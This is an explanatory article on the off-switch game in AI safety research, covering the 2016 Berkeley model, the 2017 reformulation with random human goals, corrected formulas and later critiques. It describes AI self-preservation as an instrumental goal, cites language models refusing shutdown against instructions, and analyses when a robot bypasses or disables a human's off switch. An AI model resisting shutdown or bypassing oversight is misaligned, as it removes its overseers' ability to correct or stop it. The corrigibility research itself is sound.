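# A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (Wängberg, Böörs, Catt, Everitt and Hutter, 2017)

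## The off-switch game and why it was reworked in 2017

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* is a 2017 paper on AI safety by Tobias Wängberg, Mikael Böörs, Elliot Catt, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. It analyses a small mathematical model in which a robot may carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human either approve it or switch the robot off. The question is when the robot will leave the decision to a human who sometimes gets it wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, had devised the game a year earlier and answered the question for one kind of human mistake and one kind of robot belief. Wängberg and his colleagues set out to answer it for any kind of mistake and any kind of belief.

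The eleven-page paper appeared in the proceedings of AGI 2017, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Melbourne that August. It grew out of a MIRIx workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, encouraged mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to run their own MIRIx workshops and offered to pay their expenses. These ranged from a few friends reading papers together to several days of research. Everitt was the contact for the Canberra group. MIRI's *August 2017 Newsletter* announced the paper as work on corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

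### Why a machine might resist shutdown

A machine that plans towards a goal may have a reason to keep people from pressing its off button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this argument from Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal. The machine only has to work out that it will fail at its task if someone turns it off first, which requires no fear of death or built-in instinct. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others had argued that no AI would resist unless somebody programmed it to protect itself, and the Berkeley group built their model partly to move beyond these informal arguments.

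Later work states the argument as a theorem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which concerns agents that can change the chance of someone pressing a shutdown button. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent is indifferent to the tampering itself. An agent that meets the conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers the other future. The paper also considers whether this makes shutdown catastrophically difficult. There is some evidence from real systems too. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites experiments in which language models refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, in some cases against explicit instructions.

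Wängberg and colleagues name four remedies, and Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, give the same list:

- Designers can make the machine indifferent, by adjusting its reward so that it does no better and no worse when someone shuts it down.
- They can keep it ignorant, in the sense that it acts as if shutdown were certain not to happen and so takes no steps against it.
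- They can give it a preference for shutdown, so that it turns itself off once it does damage or becomes dangerously capable.
- They can leave it uncertain about its own goal, so that it treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what the goal is.

An agent may prefer shutdown because of how its rewards are scaled. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied an idealised agent for which death is equivalent to a reward of 0 from then on. If its other rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and if they range from −1 to 0, it is the best. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scheme that makes shutdown the machine's main goal and useful work a secondary one. A system too weak to reach the main goal would do the work instead, while one strong enough to break its containment would shut itself down.

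The off-switch game models the last remedy on the list, uncertainty. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) say in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that uncertainty yields corrigible agents "under some assumptions" about how rational the human is and how uncertain the agent is. The game lets us state those assumptions.

### The original game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues circulated the game in 2016 and published it in 2017 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act, which covers anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, written w(a), by proposing the action a and waiting for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the human is U_a, which may be positive or negative, and the value is 0 if the robot is off.

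| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would approve | Payoff if the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Defer, w(a) | U_a | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only aim is to maximise value for the human. They differ in what they know. The human knows U_a but cannot write her preferences down as instructions, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U_a. (The human's knowledge is a strong assumption. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, object that real people have only limited information.)

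Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human approves an action of value U_a, and let E stand for the expected value, an average weighted by the robot's own probabilities. Deferring is then worth E[π(U_a)U_a], since the robot delivers U_a when the human approves and 0 when she does not. Acting is worth E[U_a]. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the gap between deferring and the better of the two alternatives:

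Δ = E[π(U_a)U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

The robot does best to defer if Δ is above zero and to decide for itself if Δ is below zero.

Now suppose that the human is rational, which in this model means that she approves exactly when U_a is zero or more. Deferring differs from acting only in the cases where she stops the action, and she stops it only when it would do harm. So the robot that defers instead of acting saves the expected loss L: the probability that the action is bad times the average size of the harm when it is. Compare deferring with switching off, and the only difference lies in the cases where she approves. There the robot picks up the expected gain G, which is the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is. The incentive is whichever advantage is smaller:

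Δ = min(G, L)

Neither G nor L can be negative, so a robot facing a rational human never loses by deferring. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both positive and deferring is strictly the best move. This is the game's main theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken it to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the robot learns from the human's answer whether U_a is positive or negative before anything irreversible happens.

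*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel, and thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The difference of 8 is L, a 0.4 chance of a harm that averages 20. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the room, and asking is worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking straight away. The theorem guarantees that Rob has an incentive to ask but sets no minimum size for it, and an advantage of 0.5 could easily be outweighed by the risk that Alice answers wrongly.

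### When the human makes mistakes

The problem is clearest when the robot is certain of the action's utility. Suppose it knows that U_a is 10 and that the human approves such actions 95% of the time. Acting is then worth 10, and deferring is worth 9.5. In general, a robot certain that an action is good loses U_a(1 − π(U_a)) by deferring, and one certain that it is bad loses |U_a|π(U_a). (The 2016 text reverses these two cases.) If the human never errs, both losses are zero and the robot is indifferent about deferring. If she might err on the action in question, a certain robot has no reason to ask, because her answer gives it no new information and may stop it from doing the right thing.

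Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes behave this way. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. The toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving, let alone respond sensibly, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The argument depends on the passenger's capacity to reason, and they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

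Uncertainty alone does not give a robot a reason to defer either. If the human approves with a fixed probability p regardless of what the action is worth, deferring to her is worth pE[U_a], which is never more than the larger of E[U_a] and 0. The robot learns nothing about the action's worth from her choice. The Berkeley group argue that the 2015 work on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues was in effect about a human like this, which is why it could at best make a robot indifferent to its off switch. For a robot to have a positive reason to defer, it must be unsure what the human wants, and her choices must depend on what she wants.

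Most people fall somewhere between the rational human and the coin-tosser. For these cases the original paper uses the soft-max human, who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when much is:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U_a/β))

The parameter β sets how error-prone she is. At β = 1, she wrongly rejects an action worth 1 about 27% of the time and an action worth 5 less than 1% of the time. She wrongly approves actions worth −1 and −5 at the same rates, respectively. As β shrinks towards zero, she becomes rational, and as it grows, her chance of approving any given action approaches 50%.

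For the robot's belief the paper takes a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². It then shows that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U_a)] − |μ|P(C)

where C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own, and π′ is the rate at which her probability of approval rises with the value of the action. The second term is what her overrulings would cost if they were random. The first is the credit she earns because they are not, and the robot's uncertainty multiplies it. So there is a trade-off: the less sure the robot is, the more human error it will put up with.

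That formula still leaves two averages to calculate. Agrawal and colleagues removed them in 2026 with an exact boundary. For a soft-max human and a normal belief, deferring is optimal if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

The proof starts with positive μ, where the robot's alternative to deferring is to act. The expected loss from deferring is then the average of U_a/(e^(U_a/β) + 1), which is the action's value times the probability that the human rejects it. Factoring out e^(−U_a/(2β)) leaves an odd function, one whose values at x and −x cancel. Multiplying the bell curve for U_a by the extracted factor rescales it and moves its centre from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). If the new centre is zero, the positive and negative contributions cancel and the robot is indifferent. Acting is better if the centre is above zero, and deferring is better if it is below. A symmetry argument covers negative μ, where the alternative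 is switching off.

A robot whose belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 2 puts the chance that the action is harmful at about 31% and expects acting to be worth 1. The boundary is 4/(2β), or 2/β, so the robot defers as long as β is at most 2.

| β | Largest mean at which the robot defers | Value of deferring | Δ | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (rational) | no limit | 1.40 | 0.40 | defer |
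| 1 | 2 | 1.21 | 0.21 | defer |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | defer or act |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.79 | −0.21 | act |

A human with β = 2 misjudges an action worth 2 or −2 about 27% of the time, so this robot tolerates a fair amount of error. A robot with a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation of 2 is more confident, and it defers only if β is 0.2 or less. The car with the toddler is in roughly this position. A robot with a mean of −10 also refuses to defer, but this is less alarming because it switches itself off.

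An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers should not simply make robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The robot's incentive to defer kept rising with its uncertainty, but the value it produced peaked when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, then fell. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose among.

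Wängberg and colleagues had two objections to this setup. The first is that the human is not a player in the game-theoretic sense. A player has payoffs and picks the move that serves them best, given what the other players do. The soft-max human has payoffs, but a fixed formula determines how often she approves, so only the robot is optimising. Agrawal and colleagues, who keep the soft-max human, acknowledge this by calling the robot the sole decision-maker, though they still call the model a game.

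Wängberg et al. also object that normal beliefs and soft-max errors are special cases, and usually unrealistic ones. The objection is fair but applies to only part of the original analysis. The theorem about rational humans holds for any belief, and the definition of Δ holds for any pattern of approval. But when the human can err, the formula for Δ in terms of μ and σ requires a normal belief, and the σ²/(2β) boundary also requires soft-max errors. A robot that thinks an action will probably help a little but might be catastrophic does not have a normal belief. A supervisor who panics errs more often when the stakes are high, whereas soft-max errors become less likely as the stakes rise. Wängberg et al. addressed both complaints by replacing the erring human with a rational player whose goals are random.

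## The 2017 model: an erring human as a rational player with random goals

### Treating mistakes as different goals

Wängberg and colleagues model the erring human as a rational player by placing the mistake in her goals instead of her reasoning. She always chooses correctly for the goal she is pursuing, but that goal is sometimes the wrong one.

"A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game" mentions two sources of human error. People's preferences can be inconsistent, and people can be too slow to process the available data, as in stock trading that happens within milliseconds. In such cases the robot may reason better and faster than the human while still knowing less about what she wants. The model does not depend on where an error comes from, though. The human can only approve the action or switch the robot off, so every error means choosing the worse option, and the robot only needs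 to know how likely that is. A human is p-rational if she picks the better option with probability p. A rational human has p = 1, and one who decides by tossing a fair coin has p = 0.5.

Let u be the human's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. Proposition 4 in the paper shows that a p-rational human behaves exactly like a rational player whose goal is random, maximising u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. The proof is that −u reverses her ranking of the two options, so a player who maximises −u chooses the option that is worse under u.

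Suppose a room is worth −20 to Alice, the hotel guest from Russell's example, and p is 0.9. With probability 0.9 she compares −20 with 0 and turns the room down, and with probability 0.1 she compares +20 with 0 and approves it. Someone who saw only her answers could not tell her apart from an Alice who never wants the room but approves it by mistake 10% of the time.

Wängberg and colleagues call the human anti-rational when she maximises −u. This is a way to model mistakes, and doesn't mean that people who make them want to harm themselves. It works only when there are exactly two options. If Alice could also choose a cheaper hotel, she might err by taking her second choice, whereas a player who maximises −u would always take her last choice.

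### Two hidden draws

The robot is now unsure both what the action is worth and whether the human is rational or anti-rational, so it does not know which game it is playing. The standard treatment is the Harsanyi transformation, which adds a fictitious player called Nature. Nature draws the unknown facts at the start, from probabilities that the players know, and everyone then plays one larger game. The robot knows the rules of this larger game but not what Nature drew.

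Wängberg and colleagues apply the transformation twice, once for the action and once for the human. Play then runs as follows:

1. Nature draws U_a, the value of the action to the human.
2. Nature draws the human's type, which decides whether she will maximise u or −u.
3. The robot acts, defers or switches itself off.
4. If the robot has deferred, the human approves the action or switches the robot off.

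The robot observes neither draw. The chance of drawing a rational human may differ between good and bad actions, so the model uses two probabilities instead of the single number p. Her accuracy on good actions, p_r+, is the probability that she decides correctly when U_a is zero or more, and her accuracy on bad actions, p_r−, is the corresponding probability when U_a is negative. A supervisor who is reluctant to say no would have a high p_r+ and a low p_r−.

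The Berkeley group had treated the game as cooperative because both players received the same payoff. Wängberg and colleagues call their version non-cooperative because the robot and the human can disagree about what is good for her, even though that is all the robot wants. If the robot believes she is too irrational to judge, it will not want her to decide.

### The four subgames

Nature could draw any value of U_a, so the game has many branches, but most of them are equivalent. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number never changes which move is best, so an action worth 3 and an action worth 300 lead to the same play. Only the sign of U_a matters, so Wängberg and colleagues scale every good action to 1 and every bad one to −1. (They count U_a = 0 as good, since both players are then indifferent.) This leaves four subgames, one for each combination of sign and type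 of human.

The table shows what happens in each. Both players get 0 whenever the action does not go ahead. A pair of moves is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by being the only one to switch.

| Action | Human | Payoffs if the action goes ahead (robot, human) | Human's answer if asked | Robot's moves in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Rational | 1, 1 | Approves | Act or defer |
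| Good | Anti-rational | 1, −1 | Switches robot off | Act |
| Bad | Rational | −1, −1 | Switches robot off | Defer or switch itself off |
| Bad | Anti-rational | −1, 1 | Approves | Switch itself off |

When the human is rational, the two players have the same payoffs. When she is anti-rational, their payoffs sum to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A robot that knew which subgame it was in would never need to defer. It could act whenever the action was good and switch itself off whenever the action was bad. Deferring only ties with those moves when the human is rational, and it loses to them when she is anti-rational. Knowing the sign of U_a would be enough, whatever the human's type. This is the earlier result about certain robots in another form. (In summarising the original paper, Wängberg and colleagues describe a certain robot's incentive to defer to a rational human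 as positive, but it is zero.)

The equilibria of the four subgames do not settle what the robot should do, because it cannot tell the subgames apart and has to pick one move for all of them. Acting is right in two of them and switching off is right in the other two. Deferring is the only move that can turn out well both when the action is good and when it is bad. Whether deferring is the best choice depends on how likely each subgame is and how much is at stake in it, so the robot has to average each move's value over all four.

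The average also needs the actual sizes of the gains and losses. Scaling them all to 1 and −1 is harmless within a subgame but would invalidate comparisons between subgames. For example, an action with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 would seem well worth taking if every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1.

### What each move is worth

Wängberg and colleagues compute the averages from five numbers, which they call primary statistics. Two are the accuracies p_r+ and p_r−, and the other three describe the robot's belief about the action. The hotel example that Neth takes from Russell, in which values are spread evenly from −40 to 60, gives figures for those three.

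| Statistic | Meaning | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| p_u+ | Probability that the action is good | 0.6 |
| e_u+ | Average value of the action when it is good | 30 |
| e_u− | Average value of the action when it is bad | −20 |
| p_r+ | Human's accuracy on good actions | depends on Alice |
| p_r− | Human's accuracy on bad actions | depends on Alice |

The probability that the action is bad, p_u−, is 1 − p_u+, or 0.4 here. The expected gain and expected loss from the original game follow directly:

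G = p_u+ · e_u+ = 0.6 × 30 = 18

L = −p_u− · e_u− = 0.4 × 20 = 8

The paper's main result, Theorem 9, gives the value of each move. Written with G and L, and correctly stated, it is:

| Robot's move | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act | G − L |
| Defer | p_r+·G − (1 − p_r−)·L |

A robot that acts collects the whole expected gain and suffers the whole expected loss. A robot that defers collects the gain only when the human rightly approves a good action, and it suffers the loss only when she wrongly approves a bad one. (Multiplying an average accuracy by an average value in this way assumes that her accuracy does not vary with the size of the gain or loss, as it does for the soft-max human.)

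For Rob, the table gives the same values as before, 10 for booking outright and 18 for asking a rational Alice. If Alice is instead right 90% of the time about both good and bad rooms, asking is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4.

Making the human a rational player does not change any of these values. Her best answer depends only on U_a and her own type, so she never has to guess the robot's intentions, and the robot faces the same calculation as in the original game. In the notation of that game, π(U_a) is p_r+ for good actions and 1 − p_r− for bad ones, and E[π(U_a)U_a] equals the value of deferring in the table. The gain in generality comes from separating actions by the sign of their utility, which the Berkeley group could have done with a human who errs, without giving her random goals.

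Wängberg and colleagues describe their five statistics as both sufficient and necessary. They are sufficient, and all five are needed to fill in the game tree, but the values of the moves depend only on G, L and the two accuracies. p_u+ and the two averages affect those values only through G and L. If another robot sees a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 80, its belief is very different from Rob's, but its G is also 18 and its L is also 8, so every move is worth the same to it as to Rob. Doubling both G and L doubles the value of every move without changing their order, so if G is positive, the best move depends only on the ratio L/G and the two accuracies.

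### Two slips in the published formulas

The June 2017 preprint contains two errors in its formulas, so anyone who uses the formulas as printed will get wrong answers. Both errors appear unchanged on page 175 of Springer's AGI 2017 proceedings.

One is in the statement of Theorem 9, where the value of deferring appears as

p_u+·p_r+·e_u+ + p_r−·p_u−·e_u−

which in terms of G and L is p_r+·G − p_r−·L. The factor on the loss should be 1 − p_r−, the probability that the human wrongly approves a bad action. The proof directly below the theorem has the right factor, and the explanation after the proof also describes the loss as the result of an irrational approval.

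In the hotel example with a rational Alice, the printed formula gives asking a value of 18 − 8 = 10, but the true value is 18. Asking would then be no better than booking outright, which contradicts the main theorem of the original game. If Alice instead approves every room, good or bad, then p_r+ is 1 and p_r− is 0. Asking her is then the same as booking and is worth 10, but the printed formula gives 18.

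The other slip is in Corollary 10, which is supposed to tell us when acting beats deferring. The printed condition is

−p_u+·p_r+·e_u+ + p_u−·p_r−·e_u− > 0

or, in shorter form, −p_r+·G − p_r−·L > 0. Nothing on the left can be positive, so the condition never holds. Taken literally, it means that no robot should ever prefer acting to deferring, however bad the human's judgement. The correct condition is

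(1 − p_r+)·G > p_r−·L

The left side is the gain that the human would wrongly block, and the right side is the harm she would rightly prevent. In the paper's proof of the corollary, the missing term p_u+·e_u+ appears without explanation in the third line, and the algebra is correct from there on. If Alice tosses a coin, for instance, booking is worth 10 and asking her is worth 5, so Rob should prefer booking. The printed expression comes to −13, which wrongly implies that he should not. The corrected condition compares 9 with 4, and the difference is the 5 that Rob would give up by asking.

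Neither slip undermines the method, since the proof of the theorem contains the correct value of deferring. But they matter to anyone who wants to program the rule or check an example against it.

### How accurate the human has to be

Corollary 10 compares deferring only with acting. A complete rule also has to compare it with switching off, and the corrected theorem makes that easy. Deferring is at least as good as acting if p_r−·L is at least (1 − p_r+)·G. It is at least as good as switching off if p_r+·G is at least (1 − p_r−)·L. Dividing through by G and the relevant accuracy terms gives a range that does not appear in the paper:

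(1 − p_r+) / p_r− ≤ L/G ≤ p_r+ / (1 − p_r−)

Deferring is optimal when L/G lies in this range. If the ratio is lower, the action is promising enough for the robot to go ahead without asking. If it is higher, the action is so risky that the robot does better to switch itself off than to let the human approve it by mistake. (When the human never errs on bad actions, the upper limit disappears.)

The range exists only if the two accuracies sum to at least 1. The human approves good actions at the rate p_r+ and bad ones at the rate 1 − p_r−. If the sum is above 1, she approves good actions more often than bad ones, so her approval is some evidence that an action is good. At exactly 1, she approves both equally often, like the human with a fixed approval rate in the original paper, and the range shrinks to the single point L = G, where all three moves are worth 0. Below 1, she approves bad actions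 more often than good ones. The robot could then do better by using her answers and doing the opposite, but the game doesn't allow this because deferring means accepting her decision.

In the hotel example L/G is 8/18, or about 0.44, and booking outright is worth 10. Here is how Rob fares with different versions of Alice:

| Accuracy on good rooms | Accuracy on bad rooms | L/G at which deferring is optimal | Value of asking | Rob's best move |
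|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any | 18 | ask |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 to 9 | 15.4 | ask |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.43 to 2.33 | 10.2 | ask |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 only | 5 | book |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | none | 2.4 | book |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.10 to 1.90 | 13.1 | ask |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 to 10 | 8.6 | book |

If Alice has the same accuracy p on good and bad rooms, asking is worth 18p − 8(1 − p), or 26p − 8. That reaches 10 when p is 18/26, so Rob should ask her if she is right at least 69.2% of the time. In general, a human who is equally accurate in both cases has to be right with probability at least max(G, L)/(G + L). This requirement is lowest, at 50%, when G and L are equal and the robot has no idea whether to go ahead. It rises as the robot becomes more certain about what to do. With the earlier range of −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so Alice has to be right 98.8% of the time before Rob will ask. The Berkeley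 group's trade-off between confidence and tolerance for error therefore holds beyond normally distributed beliefs.

Alice's accuracies add up to the same total in the last two rows of the table, but Rob asks her in only one of them. He would book the room without asking, so her answer matters only when she says no. If she turns down half of all good rooms, Rob loses 9 in gains by asking her and avoids only 7.6 in harm, so he ignores her. He does ask the Alice who turns down only 5% of good rooms, because he then loses 0.9 and avoids 4, even though she lets half of the bad ones through.

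The results reverse if Rob is pessimistic. Suppose the room is worth anything from −60 to 40, so that G is 8 and L is 18. Rob would now leave the room unbooked, so Alice's answer makes a difference only when she says yes. Asking the Alice who is hard to please is worth 3.1, which is better than doing nothing, but asking the easygoing one is worth −1.4 because she approves too many bad rooms. A robot therefore needs to be able to trust the answer that would change its decision, which is a refusal if it leans towards acting and an approval if it leans towards holding back.

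## Whether the model covers every kind of human error

Wängberg and colleagues conclude that they have given "a complete characterisation" of the robot's behaviour for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality. They say the human's probability of approving the action may depend on U_a in any way. Later authors have accepted this. Garber and colleagues credit them with relaxing the soft-max model of human error, and Agrawal and colleagues credit them with generalising the game.

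The model can represent any human error in a choice between two options, because the probability p in Proposition 4 can differ for every value of U_a. The formula in Theorem 9, the main result, is less general. Even with its misprint corrected, it is guaranteed to give the right value of deferring only if the human's accuracy does not vary with how much is at stake. The soft-max human's accuracy does vary, so the formula fails for the case it was meant to generalise.

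### How the formula loses track of the stakes

The problem starts when Wängberg and colleagues merge the branches of the game tree according to the sign of U_a. Before that step, the probability that the human is rational can differ between an action worth 1 and an action worth 10. Afterwards, the model has one accuracy for all good actions and one for all bad ones.

The proof of the theorem then multiplies the probability that the action is good and the human rational by the average value of all good actions. It should use the average value of the good actions that she judges correctly. The two averages are equal if she is as accurate about small gains as about large ones. If she is more careful when more is at stake, the good actions she approves are worth more than the average good action, and the bad ones she approves do less harm than the average bad action.

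A small counterexample, not taken from any of the papers, shows how much this can matter. The robot thinks the action is worth 10, 1, −1 or −10, and it may have either of two supervisors. One always judges correctly when the stakes are large (10 or −10) and guesses when they are small. The other panics when the stakes are large, so she guesses then and judges correctly only when they are small.

| Value of the action | Probability | Accuracy of the careless supervisor | Accuracy of the panicky supervisor |
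|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The expected gain G is 4.4 and the expected loss L is 1.1, so acting is worth 3.3. Both supervisors are right 75% of the time about good actions and 75% of the time about bad ones. The formula therefore gives the same value for deferring to either of them:

0.75 × 4.4 − 0.25 × 1.1 = 3.025

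That is less than 3.3, so a robot using the formula would act without asking. But deferring to the careless supervisor is really worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 4.15

and the robot gives up 0.85 by bypassing her. The good actions that she approves are worth 7 on average, compared with 5.5 for good actions in general, and the only bad ones she ever approves cost 1.

For the panicky supervisor, the true value of deferring is 1.9. The robot is right to act, but the formula overstates the value of deferring by 1.125, and with a different belief that error would change the decision. If the four probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, acting is worth 1.1 and the formula gives 1.925 for deferring, so the robot would defer to her, even though deferring is really worth only 0.8.

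Human error probably follows the careless pattern more often than the panicky one. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) describes as an important idea in behavioural economics that people make more errors when they have less to lose from them. For people like this, the formula undervalues deferring. A robot that leans towards acting would then bypass them too readily, which is the more worrying way for a safety model to be wrong.

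The same bias appears with the soft-max human. By Agrawal and colleagues' exact boundary, the earlier robot, whose belief is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, should defer as long as β is at most 2. At β = 1, the human correctly judges about 82% of good actions and 74% of bad ones. With those averages, the formula values deferring at 1.04, while the true value is 1.21. Acting is worth 1, so the robot still correctly defers. But the formula's value for deferring falls below 1 when β reaches about 1.2, so between there and 2 the robot would act when it should defer.

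### Weighting accuracy by the stakes

The repair is to count the human's decisions by value instead of by number. Replace p_r+ with q+, the share of the expected gain that she lets through, and p_r− with q−, the share of the expected loss that she blocks:

q+ = E[π(U_a)U_a | U_a ≥ 0] / e_u+

q− = E[(1 − π(U_a))U_a | U_a < 0] / e_u−

Deferring is then worth q+·G − (1 − q−)·L for any belief and any pattern of error, provided that G and L are finite and positive so that the shares exist. The careless supervisor lets through 4.2 of the 4.4 in gains and blocks 1.05 of the 1.1 in losses, so both her weighted accuracies are 0.9545, and the formula now gives the correct value of 4.15. The panicky supervisor's weighted accuracies are both 0.5455, which gives 1.9.

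The rules about L/G and the minimum accuracy also hold when weighted figures replace the plain ones. With G at 4.4 and L at 1.1, a human who is equally accurate on good and bad actions needs an accuracy of 4.4/5.5, or 80%. The careless supervisor's weighted accuracy is well above that and the panicky supervisor's is well below it, although both have a plain accuracy of 75%, just under the minimum.

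A designer therefore cannot judge a supervisor by the percentage of her correct decisions alone, since both supervisors would score 75%. The designer also needs to know how much was at stake in each decision, which is harder to find out.

The repaired theorem splits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 expression for the expected value of deferring, E[π(U_a)U_a], into its positive and negative parts. Summarising each part with a single accuracy makes the comparison easy to do by hand, but the result is guaranteed to be correct only if the accuracies are weighted.

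### The objections of Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon

Other critics object to how the model represents the human. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon accept that the 2017 model is more rigorous as game theory than the original but call its setting artificial. They find it counterintuitive to model a human who makes mistakes as one who minimises her own utility. They repeat the objection in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) and call the assumption unrealistic.

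Wängberg and colleagues could reply that the minimiser only has to reproduce the choices of a person who sometimes errs. The robot's payoff depends only on the human's choices, so an unrealistic motive cannot change the value of any move. This reply works for the game as it stands, but it would fail in a game where the human had more to do.

The critics' second objection is that the robot never learns what the human wants. They start from three of Russell's principles: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the 2017 model, the robot has a belief about U_a, but the model doesn't cover how it formed that belief. The critics describe the model fairly, but this is a limit on its scope, not an error. The theorem takes a belief as its input and applies equally well to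 one the robot has learned from data.

Both papers also misdescribe p_u as the probability that the robot is uncertain. Wängberg and colleagues define p_u+ as the probability that the action is good. In the hotel example, p_u+ is 0.6 even though Rob is uncertain throughout.

### A game in which the robot learns preferences

To bring learning in, Benavoli and colleagues use a signalling game. In a game of this kind a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message, which the receiver interprets before choosing an action. Here the human is the sender and the robot is the receiver. Their version has an extra step at the end in case the robot defers:

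1. Nature draws the human's utility function and the random noise that will affect her choices.
2. The human sends a message consisting of her preferences between pairs of options.
3. The robot uses the message to estimate her utility function. It then either carries out a new option, leaves things as they are, or defers.
4. If the robot has deferred, the human chooses between the new option and the status quo.

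Their example is a robot that helps a cook make a better risotto. The recipe is fixed except for the amount of butter, which runs from 1 to 9. The cook reports that she prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on, and the robot estimates how much she would enjoy each amount. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives a best estimate for each amount and a measure of its uncertainty.

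The human errs because she perceives each option with noise. If the noise has standard deviation s, and one option is better than the other by d, she picks the better one with probability Φ(d/(√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 1, she picks the worse option 24% of the time when the difference is 1 and about 2% of the time when it is 3. Like the soft-max human, she is more accurate when the difference is larger, so the plain averages in the 2017 theorem would give wrong results for her too. But the minimiser could still reproduce her final choice exactly if Nature drew the anti-rational type with the right probability for each d.

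Proposition 4.1 in their paper has four cases:

| Human | Robot | When deferring is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain of her utility | Always, though it only ties with the better alternative |
| Noisy | Certain of her utility | Never |
| Rational | Uncertain | Always |
| Noisy | Uncertain | When its expected value is at least that of both alternatives |

These are the conclusions of the original game, now proved for beliefs that a robot has learned from preferences. Their formula for the last case shows how uncertainty can make a robot defer, because only a robot that is unsure of its estimate expects to be corrected when it is wrong. Suppose the robot expects the new option to be better than the status quo by 1, and s is 1. If the robot attaches a standard deviation of 2 to its estimate, deferring is worth 1.26 more than the status quo and acting is worth 1 more, so it defers.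 If it treats the same estimate as exact, deferring is worth only 0.76 more, so it acts.

Benavoli and colleagues then suppose that communication has a cost. The human has already sent her preferences, so that cost is the same whatever the robot does next, but deferring requires one more exchange. A robot that is certain of her utility now never defers, even to a rational human, because deferring brings no benefit to offset the cost. An uncertain robot defers only if the benefit is larger than the cost. In the hotel example, asking a rational Alice is worth 8 more than booking outright, so a small cost makes no difference. When Rob is 90% sure that she wants the room, the advantage is only 0.5, and a cost of 1 would stop him asking. Benavoli and colleagues advise anyone who wants to keep an off switch not to penalise communication from the human to the robot.

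They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the robot estimate the function in four ways. One method produced a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty, which they treat as equivalent to training an ordinary neural network. The other three tracked uncertainty, each more precisely and with more computation than the last. The robot never deferred when it used the single estimate, but it did defer with the other three methods, and its decisions differed little among them.

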